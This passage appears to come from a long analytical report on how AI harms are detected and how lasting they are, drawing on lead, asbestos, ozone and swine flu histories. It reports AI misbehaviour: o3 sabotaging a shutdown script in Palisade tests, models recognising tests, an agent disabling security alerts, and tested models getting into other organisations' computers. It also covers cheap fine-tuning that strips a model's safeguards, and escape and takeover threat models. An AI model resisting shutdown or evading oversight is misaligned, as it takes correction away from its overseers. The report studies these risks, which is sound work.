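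AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some office jobs, because the decline is steepest where AI does whole tasks and has continued after interest rates stopped rising. It is not known how much of the 19% AI caused. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they cannot yet establish the cause definitively.

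### What controlled trials add

A randomised trial creates the missing comparison group, because chance decides who gets the technology. Three trials of AI tutors published in 2026 had very different results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, by Google DeepMind, reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress there. Stronger students gained most. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low tested the Khan Academy learning website with an AI tutor in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from the website alone. Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at a US university, and report in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* that access to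 a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average student to about the 60th percentile of the original class, and a loss of 0.37 would move that student to about the 36th. Averaging the three results would be a mistake, because the students, tutors and outcomes all differed. The trials show that an AI tutor can harm learning as well as help it, and that a government can't assume a result from one school system will hold in another.

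Trials can also detect effects too small to notice otherwise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, November 2026). After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after one openly persuasive conversation.

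This is good news about covert persuasion of individuals, at least over eight weeks. But a one-point shift could still decide a close referendum if one chatbot pushed the whole electorate the same way. Pollsters would probably miss the shift, because an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. Even if they saw it, they would have no unaffected voters for comparison. The experiment also doesn't show what years of such conversations would do. The effect might accumulate, or people might learn to ignore the chatbot.

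The tutor trials have the same limitation, since each measured one setting over a short time. Comparing two classrooms cannot show how ministries and employers would react if every school used AI tutors for a decade. Education ministries might hire fewer teachers, and employers might stop trusting grades.

SIEPR's review describes a study of call-centre staff in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average and by 30% among novices. The effect on staffing would depend on how customers reacted. If the number of calls stayed the same, the company would need about 13% fewer staff, because $1/1.15 \approx 0.87$. If better service attracted 15% more calls, it would need just as many. The study measured productivity accurately, but that result could not be used to predict which would happen. Infobae reports that Goldman Sachs has since found employment in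 American call centres 39% below its trend, but there was no comparison group to show how much of the shortfall AI caused.

Some harms to public knowledge are hard to detect by measuring individual results, because each user is better off. According to SIEPR's review, AI helped less skilled writers produce better stories, but those stories were much more alike than stories people wrote without it. Scientists who adopted AI published more papers, while the range of topics studied narrowed.

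### Which harms people can trace to AI

People tend to discover a harm quickly when it happens at a definite moment and leaves a record pointing to the software. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers within a week of its release. But someone still has to check the record. OpenAI had logs of the Medicare breach from the first day but may have taken almost eight weeks to find it.

Damage to hiring takes years to establish, even though employment is measured unusually well. The first version of the Stanford payroll study came out 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and economists were still arguing about the cause a year later. Slower learning should eventually show up in exam results, but by then schools will have changed in many other ways, and researchers will struggle to isolate AI's effect.

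Other harms may never be traced to AI. A graduate can't identify a job that an employer decided not to advertise, and the employer may not know whether it would have advertised the job without AI. Nobody can measure a gradual loss of trust or variety without good records from before the change. As AI use spreads, the total effect may grow, but harm becomes harder to trace to AI because fewer unaffected people and firms remain for comparison. Collingridge, by contrast, expected wide use to reveal a technology's effects.

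A company can reduce this problem by introducing a product in stages. Researchers could measure the call-centre assistant's effect because staff received it at different times, and those still waiting served as a comparison group. A product that reaches everyone on the same day leaves no such group.

Unemployment benefits and retraining can help young people whether AI or interest rates kept them out of work. But a government deciding whether to restrict AI needs to know the cause, since restrictions would do little for graduates who were out of work because of high interest rates.

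## What earlier technologies show about foresight and repair

Four years of data cannot show how AI's slower effects will turn out, but some older technologies have records of a century or more. The European Environment Agency collected many of these records in the two volumes of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001 and 2013). For each technology, we can ask whether the harm was foreseeable at the time and whether people later undid it.

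### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped it igniting too early in the engine. In October 1922, before the fuel went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would linger over busy streets and be a "serious menace to the public health". Midgley answered that the average street would probably be free of lead, though he admitted that nobody had done any experiments.

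*Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes the early dispute over leaded petrol. In 1924 about a dozen workers who made the lead additive died, some after hallucinating, and New York State banned the fuel. A government study of animals then found no danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the study, the additive's manufacturer had the right to approve drafts, and critics said it used too few animals for too short a time. At a conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would build up so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. An alcohol additive worked equally well, but according to *Ethyl lead gas history*, executives falsely claimed there was no alternative.

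The United States and Europe took another 50 to 70 years to phase out leaded gasoline, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Children's blood lead fell quickly once the air was cleaner. But soils still contain the lead, and the damage it does to a child's brain is mostly permanent.

Collingridge cited leaded petrol as a problem that nobody could have anticipated in 1908. By 1922 somebody had anticipated it, and in 1924 a state could still ban the fuel. For a short time, people had both the information and the power to act, so the Collingridge dilemma doesn't explain why they didn't.

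### Asbestos

Commercial mining of asbestos began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. A French inspector reported about 50 deaths among textile workers in 1906. By 1918 North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* traces how little came of this. A British government study in 1930 found the lung disease asbestosis in 66% of people who had worked with the material for 20 years or more. The study probably understated the problem, because it left out workers who had already quit through illness. The rules that followed in 1931 led to two prosecutions in 37 years. Britain banned asbestos completely in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report.

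Deane could not have known that asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer that appears decades after exposure. But controlling the dust to prevent the disease she could see would also have prevented many of the cancers.

The long delay created what Gee and Greenberg call the latency lacuna. When evidence of harm arrived, companies could reply that it concerned the dustier conditions of 20 years earlier. Nobody could prove that the new conditions were dangerous until another 20 years had passed, and by then conditions had changed again.

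HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026), from the national workplace safety regulator, records 2,146 deaths in 2024, 25 years after the ban. Deaths are falling slowly, from a yearly average of 2,508 between 2011 and 2020. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims, or 65%. An earlier ban would also have removed a material that protected buildings from fire, but substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s. The harm continues in other countries. IBAS's *Global Asbestos Mortality* (2025), by a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban, cites a World Health Organization estimate of more than 200,000 deaths from exposure at work.

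### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Midgley also helped to invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. CFCs seemed safer than the chemicals they replaced because they were neither poisonous nor flammable in ordinary use. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The European Environment Agency classes the danger before 1974 as a matter of ignorance, because nobody had considered that an ozone hole was possible.

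Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, after finding it during research for another purpose. In 1987, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out the chemicals that destroy ozone. The WMO, the UN's weather agency, measured a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tonnes in 2025, 27% below the 1990–2010 average (WMO, 2026). A single year's figure depends partly on the weather, but the ozone layer has been recovering since 2000. The agency's head expects it to recover fully within a few decades (Deutschlandfunk, *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten*, 2026).

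The main benefit of the ozone treaty has been prevention, since recovery of the ozone layer will not cure people who already have skin cancer. Slides by CHE (2013), an environmental health group, cite a United Nations estimate of 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts avoided.

### Social media and adolescent mental health

Facebook started in 2004 and Instagram in 2010. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned that some teenagers might be suffering from "Facebook depression". That year 28% of American high-school students told a government survey that they had felt persistently sad or hopeless, and by 2021 the share was 42%. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise. Another psychologist, Candice Odgers, replies that the evidence does not establish this and that teenagers who are already troubled may spend more time online.

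In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. This figure could overstate the harm if unhappy teenagers go online more, or understate it if social media also affected teenagers who don't use it.

Facebook's early rollout provided a better test, because the site opened to one group of American colleges after another. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared colleges that had Facebook with those that didn't have it yet, and reported in 2022 that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This is good evidence that an early version of one site did some harm to students, but it doesn't show how much of the later rise in mental health problems among schoolchildren came from social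 media. In 2023 the US National Academies concluded that research did not support the claim that social media harms the adolescent population as a whole.

A blood test can detect lead, and mesothelioma is rare without asbestos exposure, but depression has many causes, so it is hard to tell whether social media caused a particular case. Australia acted before researchers agreed on whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and since December 2025 it has required platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts. If Jonathan Haidt is right that social media does cause such harm, these laws could protect the next group of teenagers fairly quickly, but people who grew up using it cannot repeat their adolescence without it.

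### When caution was larger than the danger

In 1973 biologists began to worry publicly about recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. Some feared that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus would escape and spread. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, under containment that matched its estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within about three years, as experiments failed to produce the feared organisms. By 1982 American regulators had approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

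The record stayed clean after the rules were relaxed and the number of experiments had grown enormously. This is much better evidence that the original danger was small than a clean record under strict containment, which might only have shown that containment worked. The precautions delayed some research, but the scientists could easily reverse them. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 request, came to regret it. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings* notes that such decisions also prevent benefits, which might have gone to different people. These lost benefits are harder to count, because a patient who would have received a treatment a year earlier does not know about the delay.

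The American response to swine flu in 1976 did more damage. In January a new strain infected 12 soldiers and one died. It resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed at least 40 million people, and every new strain experts knew of had caused a major epidemic. Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the programme that December after some recipients developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and that killed some of them.

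The decision was less foolish than its outcome suggests. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented half of such a loss, and leaving aside its side effects, the programme was worth its price at any chance of a similar pandemic above

$$\frac{135}{0.5 \times 3{,}900} \approx 7\%$$

One adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others thought distribution would then take too long, as it had in 1957. With hindsight, storage would have avoided most of the harm, because the government could still have decided against vaccinating people, which cannot be undone.

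### What the choice of cases can and cannot support

The 2001 volume covered only hazards that people acted on too late. Its editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved needless. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the editors found none strong enough to include, though they thought the millennium computer bug might be worth examining later. The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to the 2013 volume acknowledged this gap, which Hansen and Tickner's chapter was meant to fill.

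Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called over-regulation and agreed with the critics on four: swine flu, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, slow approval of food irradiation, and extra planting of maize against a blight that did not return. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, including acid rain. In another third, the science was unsettled. The rest included alarms on which no regulator had acted and cases where critics had considered only part of the risk. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced.

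The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of environmental regulation, objected in an article published by Cambridge Network that the definition of a false alarm produced this result. To count, a case needed both government action and high confidence, on a scale starting at 67%, that the danger was absent. The Alliance also complained that the chapter treated the link between the MMR vaccine and autism as an open question. That complaint is unfair, because the chapter describes large studies that found no link and leaves the case out only because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

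The broader objection is sound, because a ban removes the exposure researchers would need to study to show that a product was harmless. Needless bans therefore tend to stay in the "unsettled" group. If governments had banned leaded petrol in 1922, researchers could not have confirmed the harm by studying a generation of exposed children, and some people might now consider the ban an overreaction.

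Neither volume shows how often warnings are correct. If regulators had received 1,000 warnings, a book about 14 correct ones would look the same whether 50 or 900 of the 1,000 were correct. Hansen and Tickner started from complaints rather than a full list of precautionary rules, so their four out of 88 is not the rate of false alarms.

Environmentalists had a different complaint. Meynen (2013), in *Late lessons from early warnings*, called the second volume a must-read but objected that it studied hazards in separate chapters. Studying hazards separately can miss how they combine. According to Gee and Greenberg, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five and smoking alone by ten, but together they multiplied it by more than 50.

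### Harm that people ignored and harm that nobody foresaw

| Case | First warning | First broad action | Interval | State of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | Phase-out from the 1970s | About 50 years | Air cleaner; soil and many people still affected |
| Asbestos | 1898 | British ban, 1999 | 101 years | Deaths falling slowly |
| CFCs | 1974 | Treaty, 1987 | 13 years | Ozone layer recovering |
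| Social media | 2011 | Australian age limit, 2025 | 14 years | Extent of harm disputed |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | Voluntary pause, 1974 | Under a year | Rules relaxed; no known harm |
| Swine flu | January 1976 | Vaccination decision, March 1976 | 2 months | Programme stopped; some vaccine injuries permanent |

Nobody foresaw the damage from CFCs when they came into use, but the ozone layer is on course to recover. People foresaw serious harm from lead and asbestos early on, yet both did more lasting damage. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but they show that society does not always act on what it knows. According to the preface to the 2001 volume, quoted in the European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making*, a lack of political will seemed to matter more in these histories than a lack of trusted information.

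Hindsight can make us unfair to officials, who heard mistaken warnings as well as correct ones. It is fairer to ask whether anyone could have easily checked the warning, and whether anyone tried. Better forecasting would not have helped Deane or Henderson. Deane described the mortality statistics that would settle the question of asbestos, and in 1906 a doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people who had worked in one asbestos room. Nobody investigated. Henderson wanted an unbiased study of leaded petrol before it went on general sale.

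The two false alarms drew the quickest responses, partly because people who act early act on thin evidence and will be wrong more often. The speed of a response also depends on who bears the losses. At Asilomar, the scientists who decided to pause were the ones who would lose time, and they had reason to fear an accident in their own laboratories. Lead and asbestos companies kept the profits, while workers, children and health services bore most of the harm.

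### How far AI resembles these cases

AI is most like lead and asbestos in its incentives. For decades the lead industry and researchers it paid were the main source of information about leaded petrol, and AI companies still do much of their own testing. Critics have published warnings about AI that are specific enough to check. If a company or government declines to collect the data needed to check them, any resulting harm will be one that people were warned about, as Deane warned about asbestos, rather than a surprise like the ozone hole.

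The latency lacuna also applies to AI, but developers replace their models within months, whereas asbestos factories changed over decades. A three-year study of how a chatbot affects children's learning will describe a product that no longer exists. Its maker can always answer that the current version is better, and sometimes that will be true.

AI has spread much faster than the older technologies. *Asbestos*, by Kameda, Takahashi and colleagues, puts the peak of world consumption in 1980, a century after mining began. Leaded petrol took about 50 years to reach its peak. Generative AI reached most adults in most OECD and G20 countries within four years of ChatGPT's release. Suppose a harm takes five years to appear. A product that gains users evenly over 50 years will have reached 10% of them by then, whereas one that spreads in four years will have reached them all. AI's faster spread therefore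 makes the problem worse than these histories suggest, because more people are exposed before a harm appears. But AI may be quicker to repair, since a company can change a model on its own servers in a day, and lead in soil can't be removed that quickly. The company can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

The comparison with CFCs is weaker because AI has many uses with different effects. A given CFC molecule did the same damage whether it came from a refrigerator or a spray can, so governments could write a treaty about a list of chemicals. The same AI model can help one student learn and do another's homework, and a rule about the model cannot allow the first use while preventing the second. A treaty like the Montreal Protocol would work better for dangers that come from a model's abilities, such as help with biological weapons, than for lost jobs or weaker learning. It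 would also need a substitute for whatever it restricted. Refrigerator makers could switch to another coolant, but there may be no harmless replacement for software that displaces workers because it is useful to employers.

None of the harmful products in the table could act by itself. Asbestos behaved the same whether or not it was being inspected, but some AI models recognise when they are being tested, and an OpenAI agent disabled security alerts. Recombinant DNA is the nearest precedent, because biologists feared an organism that would multiply without human help. They responded partly by using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. That precaution relied on bacteria being unable to look for a way out, whereas in 2026 AI models under test got into other organisations' computers. The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA also took place before there were products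 to sell, when a few hundred scientists could pause the work by agreeing to do so. AI companies would have to pause while competing for business, so Asilomar is better evidence that a pause can be lifted than that AI companies could agree to one.

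## How a harm becomes irreversible

Governments eventually banned leaded petrol and asbestos and halted the swine flu vaccinations, but some of the damage outlasted its cause. AI could also do lasting damage in several ways, and the evidence is far better for some than for others.

### What "irreversible" means

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. Sunstein proposed two more useful meanings, which he extended to public health and medicine in *Irreversibility* (2010).

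One meaning of "irreversible" comes from economics, where an investment is irreversible if the investor cannot get the money back, as with spending on advertising. Anyone who makes such an investment also gives up the chance to wait for better information, so it can be worth paying to keep the choice open. Economists call the value of keeping it open "option value". For example, people who cut down an ancient redwood forest lose the option of deciding later whether to keep it.

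The other meaning comes from ethics. The extinction of a species is irreversible in this sense because nothing, including money, can take its place. Sunstein argues that treating such a loss only as a cost leaves something out. He does not claim that such things are infinitely valuable, since people limit what they spend to protect even their own children.

The two meanings do not always apply to the same case. A company that spends $50 million on software and then abandons it has made an irreversible investment but has lost only money. If the last speaker of a language dies before anyone records the language, the loss is permanent even though nobody has invested anything.

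*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) defines "practically irreversible" technological change. Such a change has long-lasting effects, is impossible or extremely costly to undo, and creates, destroys or damages something that has no functional equivalent. No group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. Electricity qualifies because removing it now would probably cause a catastrophic loss of life. Nuclear weapons also qualify because they permanently changed how great powers confront one another.

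These definitions suggest four questions about any harm. What would it take to reverse it, who could reverse it, how long would that take, and what would still be lost afterward?

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple automation rather than AI, shows that a single system can cause both harm that can be undone and harm that cannot. Between 2015 and 2019, the government estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly incomes by averaging their annual earnings, and unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It had the money and the records to reverse this, and after a court case it repaid the roughly A$751 million it had collected. But a royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Others got their money back after years of distress, and outsiders cannot tell whether repayment made up for it. In *Irreparability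 as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein counts such doubt as one way a loss can be irreparable.

### Deaths and lost earnings

Death is irreversible, so the only open question is whether AI will cause deaths on a large scale. The evidence on sudden mass casualties consists mainly of tests of dangerous capabilities and experts' estimates. AI could also cause deaths more slowly by putting people out of work, and economists have measured the effect of unemployment on death rates.

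In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter studied men in Pennsylvania who had lost long-held jobs when their employers cut staff. The men's death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, and still 10% to 15% higher 20 years later. If the effect lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier. Across 100,000 such men, the total years of life lost would be the same as if 2,500 to 3,750 of them had died at 40 instead of 80.

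Their incomes did not fully recover either. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, 1993) followed Pennsylvanians who had spent at least six years with a firm before it shrank sharply. Six years after leaving, they still earned about 25% less than they otherwise would have. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Steven Davis and von Wachter, 2011) estimated the loss over 20 years. Men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8%. For someone earning $60,000 a year, those losses are $84,000 and $168,000. If AI displaces the same number of people in two years instead of twenty, each of them may therefore lose more, because unemployment would probably be higher.

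Technology is one reason people's earnings stay lower after they lose a job. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska attributed 45% of the fall in earnings to technological change. New vacancies in workers' old occupations required skills they did not have, so they took worse-paid jobs in other occupations. This happened with earlier technologies. AI could have the same effect, or it could make new skills easier to learn.

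Most of the young people missing from AI-exposed offices were never hired, so graduates who enter the labour market in a recession are a better comparison than workers who were laid off. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadian graduates who started work in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first. The gap halved within five years and disappeared after ten, and over the decade they lost a little under half a year's pay. But recessions end, and if AI permanently reduces the demand for beginners, nobody knows whether their earnings would catch up in the same way.

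### Models that nobody can recall

On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the company. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the precaution removed about a sixth of the increase.

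If somebody discovers a serious danger in an AI model after its weights have been released, reversing the release would mean deleting every copy. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded the model and 99.9% of them delete it. Ten copies remain, and their owners can make as many more as they like. Meta faced this problem in 2023, when it gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers and someone leaked them about a week later. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating.

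Safeguards that a developer adds after training offer little protection once the weights are public. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 on extra training for Llama 2-Chat, after which it refused almost no harmful requests. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data, as Moonshot did, is harder to undo, but others can still train a model on that material.

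An irreversible release does not always lead to irreversible harm. A model that finds flaws in software becomes less useful to criminals as companies fix those flaws. Protecting people against biological weapons is slower, so a model that helps make them could stay dangerous for much longer.

Published methods are also hard to withdraw, though people can forget them. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons design depends partly on judgement that designers learn from one another, so the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb if no new generation learned that judgement. A model's weights do not depend on this kind of teaching, so a file copied in 2026 will work just as well in 2056 on a suitable computer.

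### Skills that disappear

A company can withdraw a harmful AI system from its own servers in a day, but that helps little if people can no longer do the work themselves. The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards.

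The drop in detection was 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. A large American study by Douglas Corley and colleagues (2014) linked each extra point of detection to a 3% lower risk of a later bowel cancer. If the Polish drop were real and lasting, patients examined without AI would have about a 20% higher risk of a later bowel cancer, because $1/0.97^6 \approx 1.20$.

There are good reasons to doubt that lost skill explains the whole drop. The study did not randomly assign patients to be examined with or without AI. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. Since such software usually raises detection, something else about the patients or the workload had probably changed too. The study did not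 test whether the doctors' performance recovered after a few months without AI, so it provides no evidence that the loss is irreversible.

People can usually relearn a skill while somebody still teaches it. The US Naval Academy dropped navigation by the stars when satellites seemed to make it unnecessary, then brought it back in 2015, partly because of fears about cyberattacks. It could get help from the Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it. If every hospital and medical school gives up a skill, no institution will be left to teach it once the last trained generation has retired.

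Whole economies could also come to depend on AI, like the one in *TASRA*'s story about automated firms. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a self-reinforcing process in which AI speeds up business until only more AI can keep pace. It compares the result to a power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense costs.

A country can't give up electricity, but it can close a dangerous power station, switch to another fuel or break up a monopoly supplier. Similarly, dependence on AI would be tolerable if people could still replace any particular model or company. Individual decisions would remain corrigible, in Collingridge's terms, even though the general commitment to AI would be permanent. The risk is much greater if everyone depends on one supplier, or if the replacement has the same fault.

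### Power that people cannot win back

*Reversibility and Democracy* (MacKenzie, Setälä and Kyllönen, 2025) calls reversibility essential to democracy because elections let people change course on laws and policies. Someone who gains enough power to stop people from changing course can make other harms permanent too, including ones that would have been easy to repair.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose power without any AI system seizing it. They observe that people influence governments and economies deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. People also have influence because governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century.

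If AI does most of the work a government depends on, people lose the influence they have from being able to refuse to do it. Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue from ordinary people's wages and spending. A general strike could cost it most of its income. If it raises 80% from a few AI companies instead, the same strike costs it at most a fifth. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, the security forces held back, and East Germany opened its borders a month later. Automated weapons and surveillance might let a government suppress such a protest without relying on people who could refuse.

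Kulveit and colleagues then explained why one institution might not make up for the failure of another. A state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. AI companies could spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion. Firms and countries that insisted on keeping people in charge would lose ground to those that did not. In the milder version of this future, people stay rich but have little say. In the more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Either way, the loss would be hard to reverse, because people would no longer have the money, labour and political influence to reverse it.

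*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls such a loss permanent only if people have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on machines is not enough, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to take them back. Kulveit and colleagues explain how people might lose influence better than they explain why people could never regain it.

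Their closest real-world comparison is with states funded by oil instead of taxes, which may have less reason to listen to their citizens. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) found that relying on oil and minerals had not made countries more autocratic over the long run, but Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil did start to hinder democracy in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may protect people. But every oil state has needed human soldiers and officials, so none of them shows what would happen if AI replaced those people too.

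Critics have also questioned how passive people would be. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and leaves out strikes, protests and political movements. It also assumes that AI will spread similarly everywhere, although Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811–12, as a precedent for resistance, but acknowledges that such revolts often had only short-lived effects. His point about differences between countries is stronger, because a loss of power can't be global and permanent while some large region keeps human institutions that others could copy.

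*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues had already imagined politicians who still vote on laws but rely on AI to tell them which ones to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. People could then still reverse course by voting, but only if voters and politicians could understand what they were choosing.

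The Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that people will understand a gradual danger better as it develops and can use powerful AI to respond. This is a fair reason to worry less about slow harms than about sudden ones, but it does not guarantee a response. Britain banned asbestos 101 years after the first warning about it.

The post also argues that AI that reliably does what people want might govern better than selfish or incompetent leaders, and so give people more control over their situation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly suggests that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. An airline passenger, for example, chooses the destination without flying the plane. The comparison works only while passengers can choose another airline or stay at home.

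### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, such as a takeover by a system far more intelligent than people. An accumulative catastrophe builds up through smaller harms that weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse.

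Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth, and convincing fakes have destroyed trust in the news. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

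A collapse caused by accumulated disruptions becomes irreversible only if the country also loses the ability to repair itself, for example because too few engineers and working factories remain. Suppose a country's ability to function is 100 points, each disruption removes 10, and the country can repair 5 a year. If a disruption comes every two years, the country holds steady. If one comes every year, it is down to 50 points after a decade. If the disruptions then stop, it recovers fully in another ten years, provided it can still repair 5 points a year.

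Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is so interconnected that a failure in one place quickly spreads everywhere, as Covid-19 did. This explains well how a collapse could become global, but not why it would last, since world output had passed its pre-pandemic level by 2021. A more convincing reason it would last is that no unaffected country would be left to help the others rebuild.

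She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She proposes monitoring them and looking for critical thresholds, though she accepts that finding the warning signs is still an open problem. Jedlička's criticism applies here too, because the story includes riots and wars, but nobody organises in time to prevent the collapse.

A decisive catastrophe requires an AI system that people can no longer correct. The usual argument is that a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off. A sufficiently capable system might therefore resist correction even if its goal were harmless, such as proving a theorem.

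Some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave models a set of mathematics problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. The tests were contrived, and the researchers could end them at any time. To escape correction permanently, a system would have to copy itself to computers that its developer did not control, keep them running, and withstand every attempt to stop it.

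Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) objected that the argument uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a system would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals. But the claim that intelligence can go with any goal uses the word more narrowly, to mean skill at achieving whatever goal one has. Their objection is a reason not to treat the argument as a proof, but it is only mildly reassuring, because intelligent people reflect on their goals and sometimes still do terrible things.

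### Which mechanisms have the best evidence

The table ranks the mechanisms by how strong the evidence is that they do lasting harm, starting with the strongest.

| Mechanism | What would reverse it, and who could | How long it would take | What would stay lost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Nothing | Never | Every life | Certain to be permanent; AI's future share unknown |
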